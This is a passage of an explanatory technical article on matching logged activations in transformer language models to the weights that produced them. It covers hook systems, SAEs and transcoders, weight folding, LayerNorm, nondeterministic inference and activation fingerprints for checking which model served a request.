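# Matching recorded activations to the weights of large language models

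## What do a model's weights contain, and what does an activation log contain?

A large language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learns in training. They are stored in a file as matrices and vectors, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results of computing a prediction from a particular text. They are lost when the computation ends unless someone records them in an activation log.

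Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use the weights as a wiring diagram and the logs as recordings of the wiring in use. Matching the two means identifying which weights produced a recorded number. It also includes the much harder task of determining whether a part in one recording is the same as a part in another recording, at another stage of training or in another model.

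### Inside one transformer block

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks; GPT-3 has 96 of them. The embedding, a matrix of weights, maps each input token to a vector. This vector is the first state of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every token position has its own stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each block reads the stream by multiplying it by weight matrices, then computes an output and adds it back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks, and a later block can remove something only by adding its negative.

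*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the arithmetic of a block with vectors as rows. Here is the same arithmetic with vectors as columns.

Normalisation comes first. LayerNorm takes the stream vector $z$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The scale and the shift are weights. The mean and the standard deviation are activations, because the model computes them afresh at every position. (Analysts often fold the learned scale and shift into the next matrix, which matters once one traces a value backwards.)

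Next, the attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. At position $i$ the head computes a query, compares it with the key of every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one (the softmax function does this):

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

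Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them. Textbooks usually describe stacking the results of all heads and multiplying them once by a large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one piece per head, multiplying each head's result by its piece, and adding the products gives the same output, so each head can be treated as a unit with its own weights.

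The last part of the block is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting sum, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$:

$$n = g(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,n = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}$$

In most designs, the MLP reads the stream after the heads have added their results. In the Pythia models, though, which are widely used in research, the heads and the MLP read the same state. After the final block, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

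| Module | Weights | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | one vector per vocabulary token | first state of the residual stream |
| Normalisation | scale; in LayerNorm also a shift | mean and spread of the stream, normalised vector |
| Attention head | query, key, value and output matrices | queries, keys, values, attention shares, head output |
| MLP | reading matrix, writing matrix | sums before $g$, neuron activations after $g$, MLP output |
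| Unembedding | one vector per vocabulary token | one score per vocabulary token |

The sum in the MLP formula makes the neuron a natural unit. Neuron $u$ reads from the stream through row $u$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, and its activation $n_u$ is the product of that row with the stream, passed through $g$. It then writes column $u$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, scaled by $n_u$, to the stream. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the other common terms, calling the reading vector the neuron's key and the writing vector its value. Many recent models use gated MLPs, where a neuron has two reading rows and multiplies their results but still has one writing column.

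GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has a residual stream of 768 entries and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 blocks. Each neuron has 768 weights that read from the stream and 768 that write to it, for a total of about 4.7 million per MLP. For each token, a block produces 3,072 neuron activations, each a single number that depends on all 768 of that neuron's reading weights.

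### The log entry, and two neurons worked by hand

A log entry consists of a value and five labels: the input, the token position, the layer, the module and the index within the module. An example is "Document 17, token 9, layer 12, MLP neuron 305: 0.83". The layer, module and index together make up the unit's address. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, in the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for recording activations, describes recording points whose names give the block number and the module. The remaining labels follow from a value's place in an array indexed by input, position and neuron. None of the five labels identifies the weights, so whoever makes the log has to record the model and the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) separately.

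A two-neuron MLP is small enough to do in one's head. The stream has two entries, normalisation is left aside, and $g$ sets negative sums to zero (the function known as ReLU). Neuron A reads through $(1, 0)$ and writes $(2, 1)$. Neuron B reads through $(1, -1)$ and writes $(0, 3)$. As matrices:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

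For the input $(1, 2)$, A's sum is $1\cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 2 = 1$. B's sum is $1 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 = -1$, which becomes zero. The log shows 1 and 0, and the output is $1\cdot(2,1) + 0\cdot(0,3) = (2,1)$.

This log alone reveals almost nothing about B's weights. B's writing column could be anything, since the model multiplied it by zero, and its reading row could be any pair of numbers that gives zero or less on $(1, 2)$. A's reading row is also undetermined, because $(-1, 1)$ would also have produced a 1. Only A was active, at strength 1, so the logged output equals A's writing column. The recording point also matters, since a log taken before the ReLU would have shown B's $-1$ and narrowed B's reading row to a line of candidates.

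The weights have a different gap. They determine what happens on every possible input, but they don't record which inputs occur. On $(3, 1)$, for instance, A is 3, B is 2, and the output is $(6, 9)$. B's row shows that B is active exactly when the first entry exceeds the second. Neither matrix records how often that happens, or whether any text that people actually write causes it. B could be active on every second token or never, with the same four weights in either case.

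### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A neuron is easy to locate in a model, but what it represents is often unclear. Many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, each with its own direction in activation space) than it has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on synthetic data. A network with two dimensions for five features represented only the two most important ones when all five were usually present, but represented more when each was rarely present. Larger spaces have room for many more features, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension (*Math for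 AI safety*, 2026).

In the survey preprint *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tighten the definition of superposition by requiring that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Their smallest case stores two on-or-off features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads $f_1$ as the positive part of $h$ and $f_2$ as the negative part is correct except when both features are on, because they then cancel to zero. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, this decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance of each, while no linear decoder accounts for more than half. An activation vector may therefore contain a feature that a simple linear test misses. How far real language models work like this is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests; Elhage and colleagues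 thought it very unclear what carries over from their own toy networks.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates feature directions when nobody has a list of the features. Researchers train it, as a separate network, on logged activations. An encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

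The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU or something similar. Training reduces the squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$ while a penalty or a cap keeps $z$ sparse. Entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and column $i$ of $D$ is that feature's direction. The researcher chooses the length of $z$. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries of 16 million entries for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were in use. They warn against taking such figures as counts of the model's own features. This matters for matching because a feature's index is a position in a particular trained dictionary, and a logged feature activation depends on both the model's weights and the autoencoder's.

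A transcoder has the same build and a different target. Where an SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, a transcoder takes the input $x$ of an MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

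and train it to minimise $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the second term rewards sparsity. Each feature has an encoder row and a decoder column, just as a neuron does. The attraction is that influence between features then splits neatly. What feature $i$ in one layer contributes directly to feature $i'$ in a later layer, at the same token, is $z_i$ times the dot product of $i$'s decoder column with the encoder row of $i'$. The activation $z_i$ comes from the log, and the dot product comes from the weights and is the same for every input.

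However, that connection is in the transcoder, and it holds for the model only as far as the transcoder imitates the model well. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders performed as well as SAEs or better on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But Gemma Scope, the paper that introduced a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders worse in all six layers it compared. Shi and colleagues suspect that unequal tuning may explain some of the disagreement.

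### Where the address comes from: a comparison with brain mapping

In neuroscience, matching a recorded cell to its place in the anatomy takes separate work. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded neurons in a living mouse through a microscope while it watched videos, then cut the same cubic millimetre of brain into some 28,000 slices and reconstructed its cells from electron-microscope images. The recording and the anatomy came from different instruments, months apart, so the team had to work out which recorded cell was which reconstructed one. Experts marked 2,934 landmarks, mainly cell bodies and blood vessels, that they could recognise in both sets of images. After alignment the landmarks were still off by 3.8 micrometres on average. Experts then matched 19,181 recorded units to 15,439 cells by hand. Two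 automatic methods reached 83% and 84% precision against those manual matches, and 90% after the team discarded the least clear-cut 30%. A companion paper, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, estimates that the 115,372 recorded units represent about 75,909 distinct cells. Each of these matches is a measurement and can be wrong. In a language model, the program that multiplies the stream by row 305 also puts the result in slot 305, so the slot number identifies the row unless there is a bug or a labelling mistake.

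### Four assumptions

An exact address is convenient, but most uses of a log also rely on four assumptions, which people often leave unstated.

The address "neuron 305 of layer 12" always refers to the same row and column of the weights, but what that neuron contributes to the model's behaviour may differ from text to text. This is a particular concern with polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. Superposition need not be the cause. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each on its own neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap and no information is lost. The mixing then comes from the basis, the set of axes along which the vector is read. In an MLP these axes are special because $g$ acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such axes, so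 "entry 305 of the stream" may not correspond to anything in particular.

A neuron's function does not determine its position, so the same job may be done at a different position in another model. If neurons A and B are swapped in the two-neuron example, with their rows and columns of weights moved together, the output for $(1, 2)$ is still $(2, 1)$, but the logged activations are now 0 and 1. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues this and other symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same. The neurons in a layer of 3,072 can be reordered in any way, so two models could give the same outputs for every text and still have logs that differ line by line.

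Even two analyses of the same model with the same weights may not find the same parts. They will almost certainly agree on the neurons and heads, because the architecture defines those. Features come from training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a random seed, and a different seed may give a different dictionary of features. Shi and colleagues report this for one type of SAE, trained only to preserve the model's output probabilities.

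If weights reliably showed what will be active, much of the logging would be unnecessary. One encouraging case comes from Dunefsky and colleagues, who computed, from weights alone, which vocabulary tokens would most strongly activate a transcoder feature from the first MLP of GPT-2 small. The top tokens included "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and they concluded that the feature responds to Polish surnames. But two features can have a large dot product merely because their directions overlap, even if the connection does nothing useful in the model. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe such connections as a central obstacle to reasoning about a model's circuits in general. They write that avoiding these connections was the main reason for their work on attribution graphs, which trace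 the computation for one input at a time.

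## How is a logged value traced to the weights that produced it?

A language model runs as a tree of modules, which are pieces of code that each hold some weights and carry out one step. In PyTorch, the library behind most open models, a researcher can attach a function called a hook to any module, and PyTorch passes it the module's input and output whenever the module runs. The hook can log the output by copying it to memory.

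TransformerLens adds fixed names to this through hook points, which *The Hook System* describes as modules that return their input unchanged and exist only to give hooks a named place to attach. The command `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns the output scores and every recorded array. A hook can also return an array of its own, and later modules then compute on that replacement. Hooks that a researcher adds by hand stay in place until someone removes them, so one left over from an earlier experiment can produce a log of an edited model with the usual labels.

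GPT-2 small splits the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens. The neuron activations of one block then form an array of shape 1 × 10 × 3,072, for one text, ten positions and 3,072 neurons. Software counts from zero, so entry [0, 8, 305] of the array from block 5 is the activation of neuron 305 in the sixth block at the ninth token, " city". This value traces back to the neuron's 768 reading weights and one bias, a learned constant that the model adds before applying $g$. The earlier formulas left out this bias. Other recorded arrays have different axes, which the structure page of TransformerLens lists, and their indices correspond to different slices of the weights.

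| Recorded array | Axes, apart from the input | Weights behind one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | position, head, entry | one row of that head's query matrix |
| MLP sums before $g$ | position, neuron | the neuron's reading row |
| Neuron activations | position, neuron | the same reading row |
| Attention shares | head, position, position | all query and key weights of that head |
| Residual stream | position, entry | one row of every earlier writing matrix, plus the embedding |
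| Output scores | position, vocabulary token | that token's unembedding vector |

The residual stream is unusual because each of its entries traces back in a single step to every attention head and MLP that has already written to the stream.

### Wrapping the original model or rewriting it

Earlier versions of TransformerLens loaded a model's published weights into the library's own transformer code. The project moved away from this because each new architecture took a lot of work to reimplement and any divergence from the original could introduce bugs (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Logged values could then match what the rewritten code computed but not what the original model would have computed. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, instead wraps the original code from Hugging Face, whose library and repository most open models use. An adapter for each architecture records which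 of the original modules serve as the embedding, the attention, the MLP and so on, and places uniformly named hook points around them. Larson counts 48 supported architectures and 9,000 models.

A test suite checks the computation well by comparing each adapter's outputs with the original model's. It is a weak check on the labels, because an adapter that swapped the names of two recording points would still reproduce the outputs.

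In some places, the wrapper also does more than the announcement suggests. According to the code reference, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, the basic attention wrapper runs the original module and records its inputs and outputs. For Gemma 3 and several other designs, however, the adapter recomputes attention step by step, because the original returns the attention shares but not the scores before the softmax. The general LayerNorm wrapper also recomputes its module. According to the entry for the image-reading part of Qwen3.5, the adapter does not recompute the normalisation there, because doing so would use the wrong value for the small constant that prevents division by zero, and the results would no longer match.

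According to the same reference, the hook points inside gated MLPs, the kind in Llama and Gemma, fire only in a "compatibility mode" with processed weights. Without this mode, the log contains the input and output of the whole MLP but no neuron activations. Any neuron activations logged from Llama through these hook points were therefore computed with weights that TransformerLens had altered, in ways described below.

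Documentation can mislabel a value even where the code is right. In late May 2026, the structure page of TransformerLens still listed `attn.hook_out` both as the residual stream after attention and as the output of the attention module. These vectors differ because the stream after attention is the module's output added to what was already in the stream. The June code reference shows that `attn.hook_out` is the module's output. It maps the old name for that output to `attn.hook_out`, and the old name for the stream after attention to `ln2.hook_in`, the input of the block's second normalisation. In GPT-2 small both vectors have 768 entries, so someone who took `attn.hook_out` to be the stream after attention would get no error message.

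nnsight, another widely used tool, avoids the translation. It works on any PyTorch model and uses the names in the model's own code, so a researcher asks for `model.transformer.h[6].output` in GPT-2 and for something else in Llama. These names correspond closely to those in the weight file, which makes the trace shorter. The price is that the researcher has to know each model's habits: a GPT-2 block returns a plain array, while attention modules return a bundle whose first item is the array. The paper *NNsight and NDIF* pairs the tool with a shared service that runs such requests on models too large for the researcher's own machine. For a script that has to run on twenty architectures TransformerLens is more convenient. For tracing one value in one model, native names leave less to go wrong.

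### Where one label does not mean one slice of weights

Many models compute queries, keys and values with a single fused matrix. In GPT-2 small, this matrix returns 2,304 numbers per token: 768 for queries, then 768 for keys, then 768 for values, each divided into 12 heads of 64. Entry 10 of head 5's query is in slot 330, the matching key entry is in slot 1,098 and the value entry is in slot 1,866. BLOOM, another open model, places each head's query, key and value together, one head after another. With GPT-2's sizes, slot 330 of that layout would hold entry 10 of head 1's value. The CodeGen models use another layout, for which TransformerLens has no default, so the adapter has to supply its own splitting function.

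The orientation of the stored matrix also varies. Most PyTorch layers store a matrix as outputs × inputs, but GPT-2's code stores it as inputs × outputs, so what this text calls a neuron's reading row is a column in the GPT-2 file. The MLP matrices are 768 by 3,072, so reading one the wrong way round soon causes an error because the shapes don't fit. The attention output matrix is 768 by 768, so the same mistake causes no shape error and gives wrong numbers that look plausible.

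In many recent models, several query heads share one key head and one value head. With 32 query heads and 8 key heads, key head 3 serves query heads 12 to 15. A logged key still traces to one set of weights, but query head 13 shares those weights with three other heads, so changing them affects all four. Some models also encode word order by rotating pairs of query and key entries by an angle that depends on the token's position, so an entry recorded after the rotation mixes two rows of weights. TransformerLens has hook points before and after the rotation, and only the earlier one gives the product of a single row and the input.

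DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models first use a matrix to compress the stream into a shorter vector. For queries, the model then normalises that vector, and a second matrix expands it into the heads. Keys and values share a compressing matrix. No single row of weights maps the stream to an entry of a query, and multiplying the two query matrices together doesn't produce one, because the normalisation between them divides by a number that changes from token to token. TransformerLens therefore offers no query, key or value matrix for these models, only the separate pieces.

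Some recording points don't exist in every architecture. In Pythia and other models whose heads and MLP read the same state, there is no stream "after attention and before the MLP" to record. In post-norm blocks, such as those of OLMo 2, the normalisation follows a module instead of preceding it. The same weight name can also refer to different normalisations in different models. OLMo Core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.hf.convert*, which translates weight names between Hugging Face's format and that of the OLMo models, needs special rules for `post_attention_layernorm` because the name means the attention module's own normalisation in OLMo but the normalisation before the MLP in Llama and Qwen 3. Gemma 3 has both kinds under different names.

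Attention shares may never be stored in memory as a full table, because fast attention programs compute them a block at a time and discard them after use, keeping only the head's output. To record them, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* switches to a slower method, called "eager", that produces the full table. For 2,000 tokens and 32 heads, the table has 128 million entries per layer, whereas the queries, at 128 entries per head per token, have about 8 million. It is often better to record the queries and keys and recompute the shares later, provided they are recorded after any rotation.

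A hook can also fail to run even when the model uses the module's weights. In Mamba models, which replace attention with a different mechanism, Hugging Face's code calls a convolution module while reading the prompt but bypasses it during generation and reads its weights directly. The log then contains that module's values for the prompt but not for the generated tokens.

### Logging from production engines

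vLLM, the most widely used open inference engine for serving models at high speed, packs tokens from many users' requests into one pass. It returns a two-dimensional array, total tokens by width, instead of one indexed by input, position and neuron. The array doesn't record which input each row came from, so that has to be reconstructed. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a short hook for vLLM that saves the last row as the last token, which is correct as long as only one request is running. The code also has to turn off CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that vLLM replays without rerunning the Python code, because hooks don't fire during a replay.

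*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, solves the labelling problem by reading the engine's own records of where each request begins and ends in the packed array. It also discards the surplus rows that the engine often computes past the end of an answer. When several GPUs share a model, the plug-in copies the stream from only one of them, since all hold the same stream once they have added up their partial results. This wouldn't work for neurons, which the GPUs divide among themselves. If four GPUs each hold a quarter of 3,072 neurons in order, slot 5 on the second GPU is neuron 773.

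In its developers' own test, which used a 30-billion-parameter model, 1,000 completions and one recorded layer, *vLLM-Lens* ran 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without any logging. The developers ran the test on the cluster for which they had tuned the plug-in, and they note that a newer version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU. They also ran vLLM-Lens on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that few research tools can handle.

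*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds the recording step into the CUDA graph and reserves memory for each layer in advance. Users specify what to record in a configuration file. The paper's example for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model lists 41 attention heads by layer and index, saves queries and keys, and later recomputes the attention shares to look for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads). *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) records the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream during ordinary multi-GPU generation. None of these tools, as described, includes a ready-made recorder for single neurons. Production logs mostly contain the residual stream, which is the hardest quantity to trace to particular weights.

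### Folding and centring

Even a correctly labelled value can be matched with the wrong numbers if the log and the weights follow different conventions. The usual culprit is folding. Let $\hat{x}$ be the standardised vector, before LayerNorm applies its learned scale $\gamma$ (the gain) and shift $\beta$. These two can move into the next matrix, with row $w$ and bias $b$, without any change to the result:

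$$w\cdot(\gamma\odot\hat{x}+\beta)+b \;=\; (w\odot\gamma)\cdot\hat{x} + (w\cdot\beta+b)$$

After folding, the row is $w\odot\gamma$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the normalisation module returns $\hat{x}$ alone. The model computes the same thing, but the row in memory and the recorded normalised vector have both changed.

Suppose the standardised input is $(1,-1)$, the gain is $(2, 0.5)$, the row is $(1,1)$, and there is no shift or bias. A raw log then records $(2,-0.5)$, and a folded log records $(1,-1)$.

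| | Raw log $(2,-0.5)$ | Folded log $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw row $(1,1)$ | **1.5** | 0 |
| Folded row $(2,0.5)$ | 3.75 | **1.5** |

The correct value is 1.5. Using the raw row with the folded log leaves out the gain, and using the folded row with the raw log applies it twice.

According to the TransformerLens migration guide, earlier versions folded the weights on loading, while version 3 keeps the published weights unless the user turns on compatibility mode. GPT-2 logs from before and after the upgrade can therefore have the same labels but different normalised vectors. The folded weights exist only in memory, so a log made with them won't match the file that anyone else downloads.

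Hugging Face's version of Gemma 3 stores each gain minus one and adds the one back while running, so OLMo Core has to correct for this when it converts the weights. The gain $(2, 0.5)$ would appear in the file as $(1, -0.5)$. Someone who mistakenly folded the stored numbers into the row would still happen to get the correct value, 1.5, on the input above. On the input $(1, 1)$ they would get 0.5 instead of 2.5, so one test input may not be enough to catch the mistake.

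Centring, a second change of convention, subtracts the mean from everything that modules write to the stream. This changes the stream's recorded entries but not the standardised vector, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. Neuron A of the two-neuron example, with its writing column $(2,1)$, would then write $(0.5,-0.5)$. In Llama-like models, centring would change the outputs because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean.

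TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* applies folding and centring together by default, along with two smaller changes. It centres the unembedding matrix, which shifts all the output scores at a position by the same amount and leaves the probabilities as they were. It also moves the bias of each attention head's values into the bias of the attention output. That works because the attention shares sum to one, so the head passes on the whole of this constant whatever it attends to, but the logged values lose it. The guide recommends processed weights for attributing output scores to parts of the model and raw weights for comparing outputs with Hugging Face. The change overwrites the weights in memory, with no way back short of reloading the model, and calling it twice repeats the centring. A log should therefore record the library version and every processing flag next to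 the checkpoint. (Some quantised models store rotated weights, which calls for the same care.)

In post-norm blocks, the gain cannot be folded into the writing matrix. The gain acts after the output is divided by its size, and scaling the matrix by the gain would change that size and so the result of the division.

Folding is mathematically exact, but rounding introduces small differences when a computer runs the folded model. In mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (experts), such a difference can send a token to another expert, and the log then contains values from different weights. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* advises users to skip this processing for such models or compute at higher precision.

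### The scale that depends on the input

The division by $\sigma$ can't be folded into any matrix, because $\sigma$ differs at every token. Recording $\sigma$ with a single logged value makes the arithmetic for that value exact, but the division causes problems when one wants to know how much of the value came from a particular earlier part of the model.

In a small example, RMSNorm has a gain of one and receives the stream $(7,1)$, to which one neuron added $(6,0)$ and earlier modules added $(1,1)$. The root mean square of $(7,1)$ is 5, so a later unit that reads the first entry gets $7/5 = 1.4$. If the 5 is held fixed, the neuron's share of that value is $6/5 = 1.2$. But without the neuron, the stream would be $(1,1)$, with a root mean square of 1, and the later unit would get 1, which is only 0.4 lower. The 1.2 is the neuron's share of the value that occurred, but people often describe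 it as the effect of removing the neuron.

The two differ widely in GPT-2 small. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared them for every attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The fixed-scale estimate was off by 49% of the average effect, with a confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

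They then removed the problem by dividing by a constant, the average of $\sigma$ over many tokens, and briefly retraining the model to let it adjust. Making this change everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, but making it one normalisation at a time worked. They started with the normalisations before the MLPs, trained the model a little after each removal, and added a penalty that kept $\sigma$ similar across positions. The harm to the model is measured as the rise in loss over the best version that still had LayerNorm, whether the original or a copy with the same amount of extra training. A rise of 0.025 means that the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on (geometric) average.

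| Model | Training steps | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | +0.067 | +0.086 | +0.040 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | +0.025 | +0.096 | +0.142 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | +0.014 | +0.081 | +0.218 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 130.2 against 2.44 |

The models were retrained on OpenWebText, and The Pile is a broader collection. The filter removes sequences with tokens, such as control characters, that never occur in OpenWebText. The very high average loss in the last cell is correct. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm does about as well as the original on nearly all of the unfiltered Pile, with a median loss of 1.09 against 1.01, but it gives the correct tokens very low probability on a handful of sequences, which raises the average enormously. Perhaps a constant scale is safe only on text similar to the retraining data, and LayerNorm's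 division prevents these extreme errors on other text.

In the July 2025 version of the paper, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the September workshop version, they claim only that it isn't essential for comparable performance once training is over. The weaker claim fits the table better, especially since longer retraining didn't close the gap.

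Retraining helps with tracing, but only to a limited extent. In the retrained GPT-2 small, the error of the fixed-scale estimate falls from 49% to zero because the scale is now fixed. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one activation for another, became no more accurate, although many had blamed LayerNorm for its errors. The retrained models also have different weights from the originals. Baroni and colleagues describe the internals as similar but not identical and advise caution in using one as a stand-in for the other. The largest model they converted has 1.5 billion parameters, and current large models still divide by a scale that depends on the input.

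## Can one check that a log came from a given set of weights?

A wrong checkpoint label on an activation log can go unnoticed until someone reruns the model, which is the basic test. The checker loads the claimed weights, feeds in the logged tokens, records the activations at the same addresses and compares them with the log. One pass over the whole text is enough, even if the model originally wrote it one token at a time, because the activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones, which the checker already has.

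Customers of companies that run open models have the same problem. A provider can cut costs by quantising the weights (storing each with fewer bits) or by serving a smaller model under a larger one's name. The preprint *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which some vendors' versions of Kimi K2 were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. Researchers developed most of the checking methods for this situation. The provider hands over a fingerprint (a heavily compressed activation log), and a verifier reruns the model.

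Running the same weights on the same text twice often gives slightly different numbers because the arithmetic is not exact, so the verifier cannot demand an identical match.

### Why honest runs disagree

Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Every neuron in GPT-2 small adds up 768 products, and each layer passes its rounding errors on to the next.

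*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so involves no chance. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

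He attributes the variation in a language model's results to batch size, the number of requests that the server happens to process together. He rejects the usual explanation, that a GPU runs many threads at once and adds up their results in whatever order they finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU gives the same bits every time, and a model's forward pass normally contains no operation that depends on which thread finishes first. When there are many rows to add up, each GPU core takes whole rows, but when there are few, several cores share a row and combine their partial sums. This changes the order of the additions, so a user's result depends on how busy the server was.

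This affects a checker even on an otherwise idle machine, because generating a text and rerunning it divide the work differently. Suppose an attention program works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored tokens separately from new ones. It needs three blocks for 80 stored tokens and two for 48 new ones. A rerun that processes all 128 tokens at once needs four blocks, so it adds the same numbers in a different grouping.

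The article's remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the kernels fix the size of each block of work instead of the number of blocks. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The kernels were slower, however. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds by default, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to attention. The inference engine SGLang has since adopted the kernels, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

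A checker can then test for exact equality if they have the same software and type of GPU as whoever made the log. Across different GPUs or software versions, the bits may still differ, so the checker needs to allow some tolerance.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check because rounding can send a token to a different expert, and the activations may then differ by far more than a rounding error. Some of these models also limit how many tokens each expert processes, so other users' requests can affect which expert a token gets.

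### TOPLOC: the 128 largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with rounding by keeping only the largest activations. A small activation is often what remains when two large numbers nearly cancel, so a slight error in either can change it completely. The paper compares activations recorded during generation with those from a rerun, using 2,000 Llama 3.1 8B texts, at the 2,048th generated token. The exponent, which sets a number's rough size as a power of two, agreed for 99.5% of the 128 largest final-layer activations but only 91.5% of all 4,096.

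The provider makes a fingerprint once every 32 tokens:

1. Find the 128 final-layer activations of largest magnitude, with their indices.
2. Find a number $m$ that leaves a different remainder for each of the 128 indices.
3. Compute the polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of remainder and value, using modular whole-number arithmetic to avoid further rounding.
4. Store $m$ and the polynomial's 128 coefficients, 258 bytes in total.

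The polynomial saves space because the provider no longer needs to store the indices. Suppose there are two activations instead of 128, with values 5 at index 1 and 9 at index 3. The line $3 + 2x$ passes through both points, so the provider stores only the coefficients 3 and 2. A verifier whose largest activations are also at indices 1 and 3 recovers 5 and 9. If the verifier's largest activations are at 2 and 4, the line gives 7 and 11, which are unrelated to the activations at those indices.

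The verifier's part is as follows:

1. Run the claimed model over the whole text and find its 128 largest activations at the same token.
2. Evaluate the stored polynomial at the remainders of their indices.
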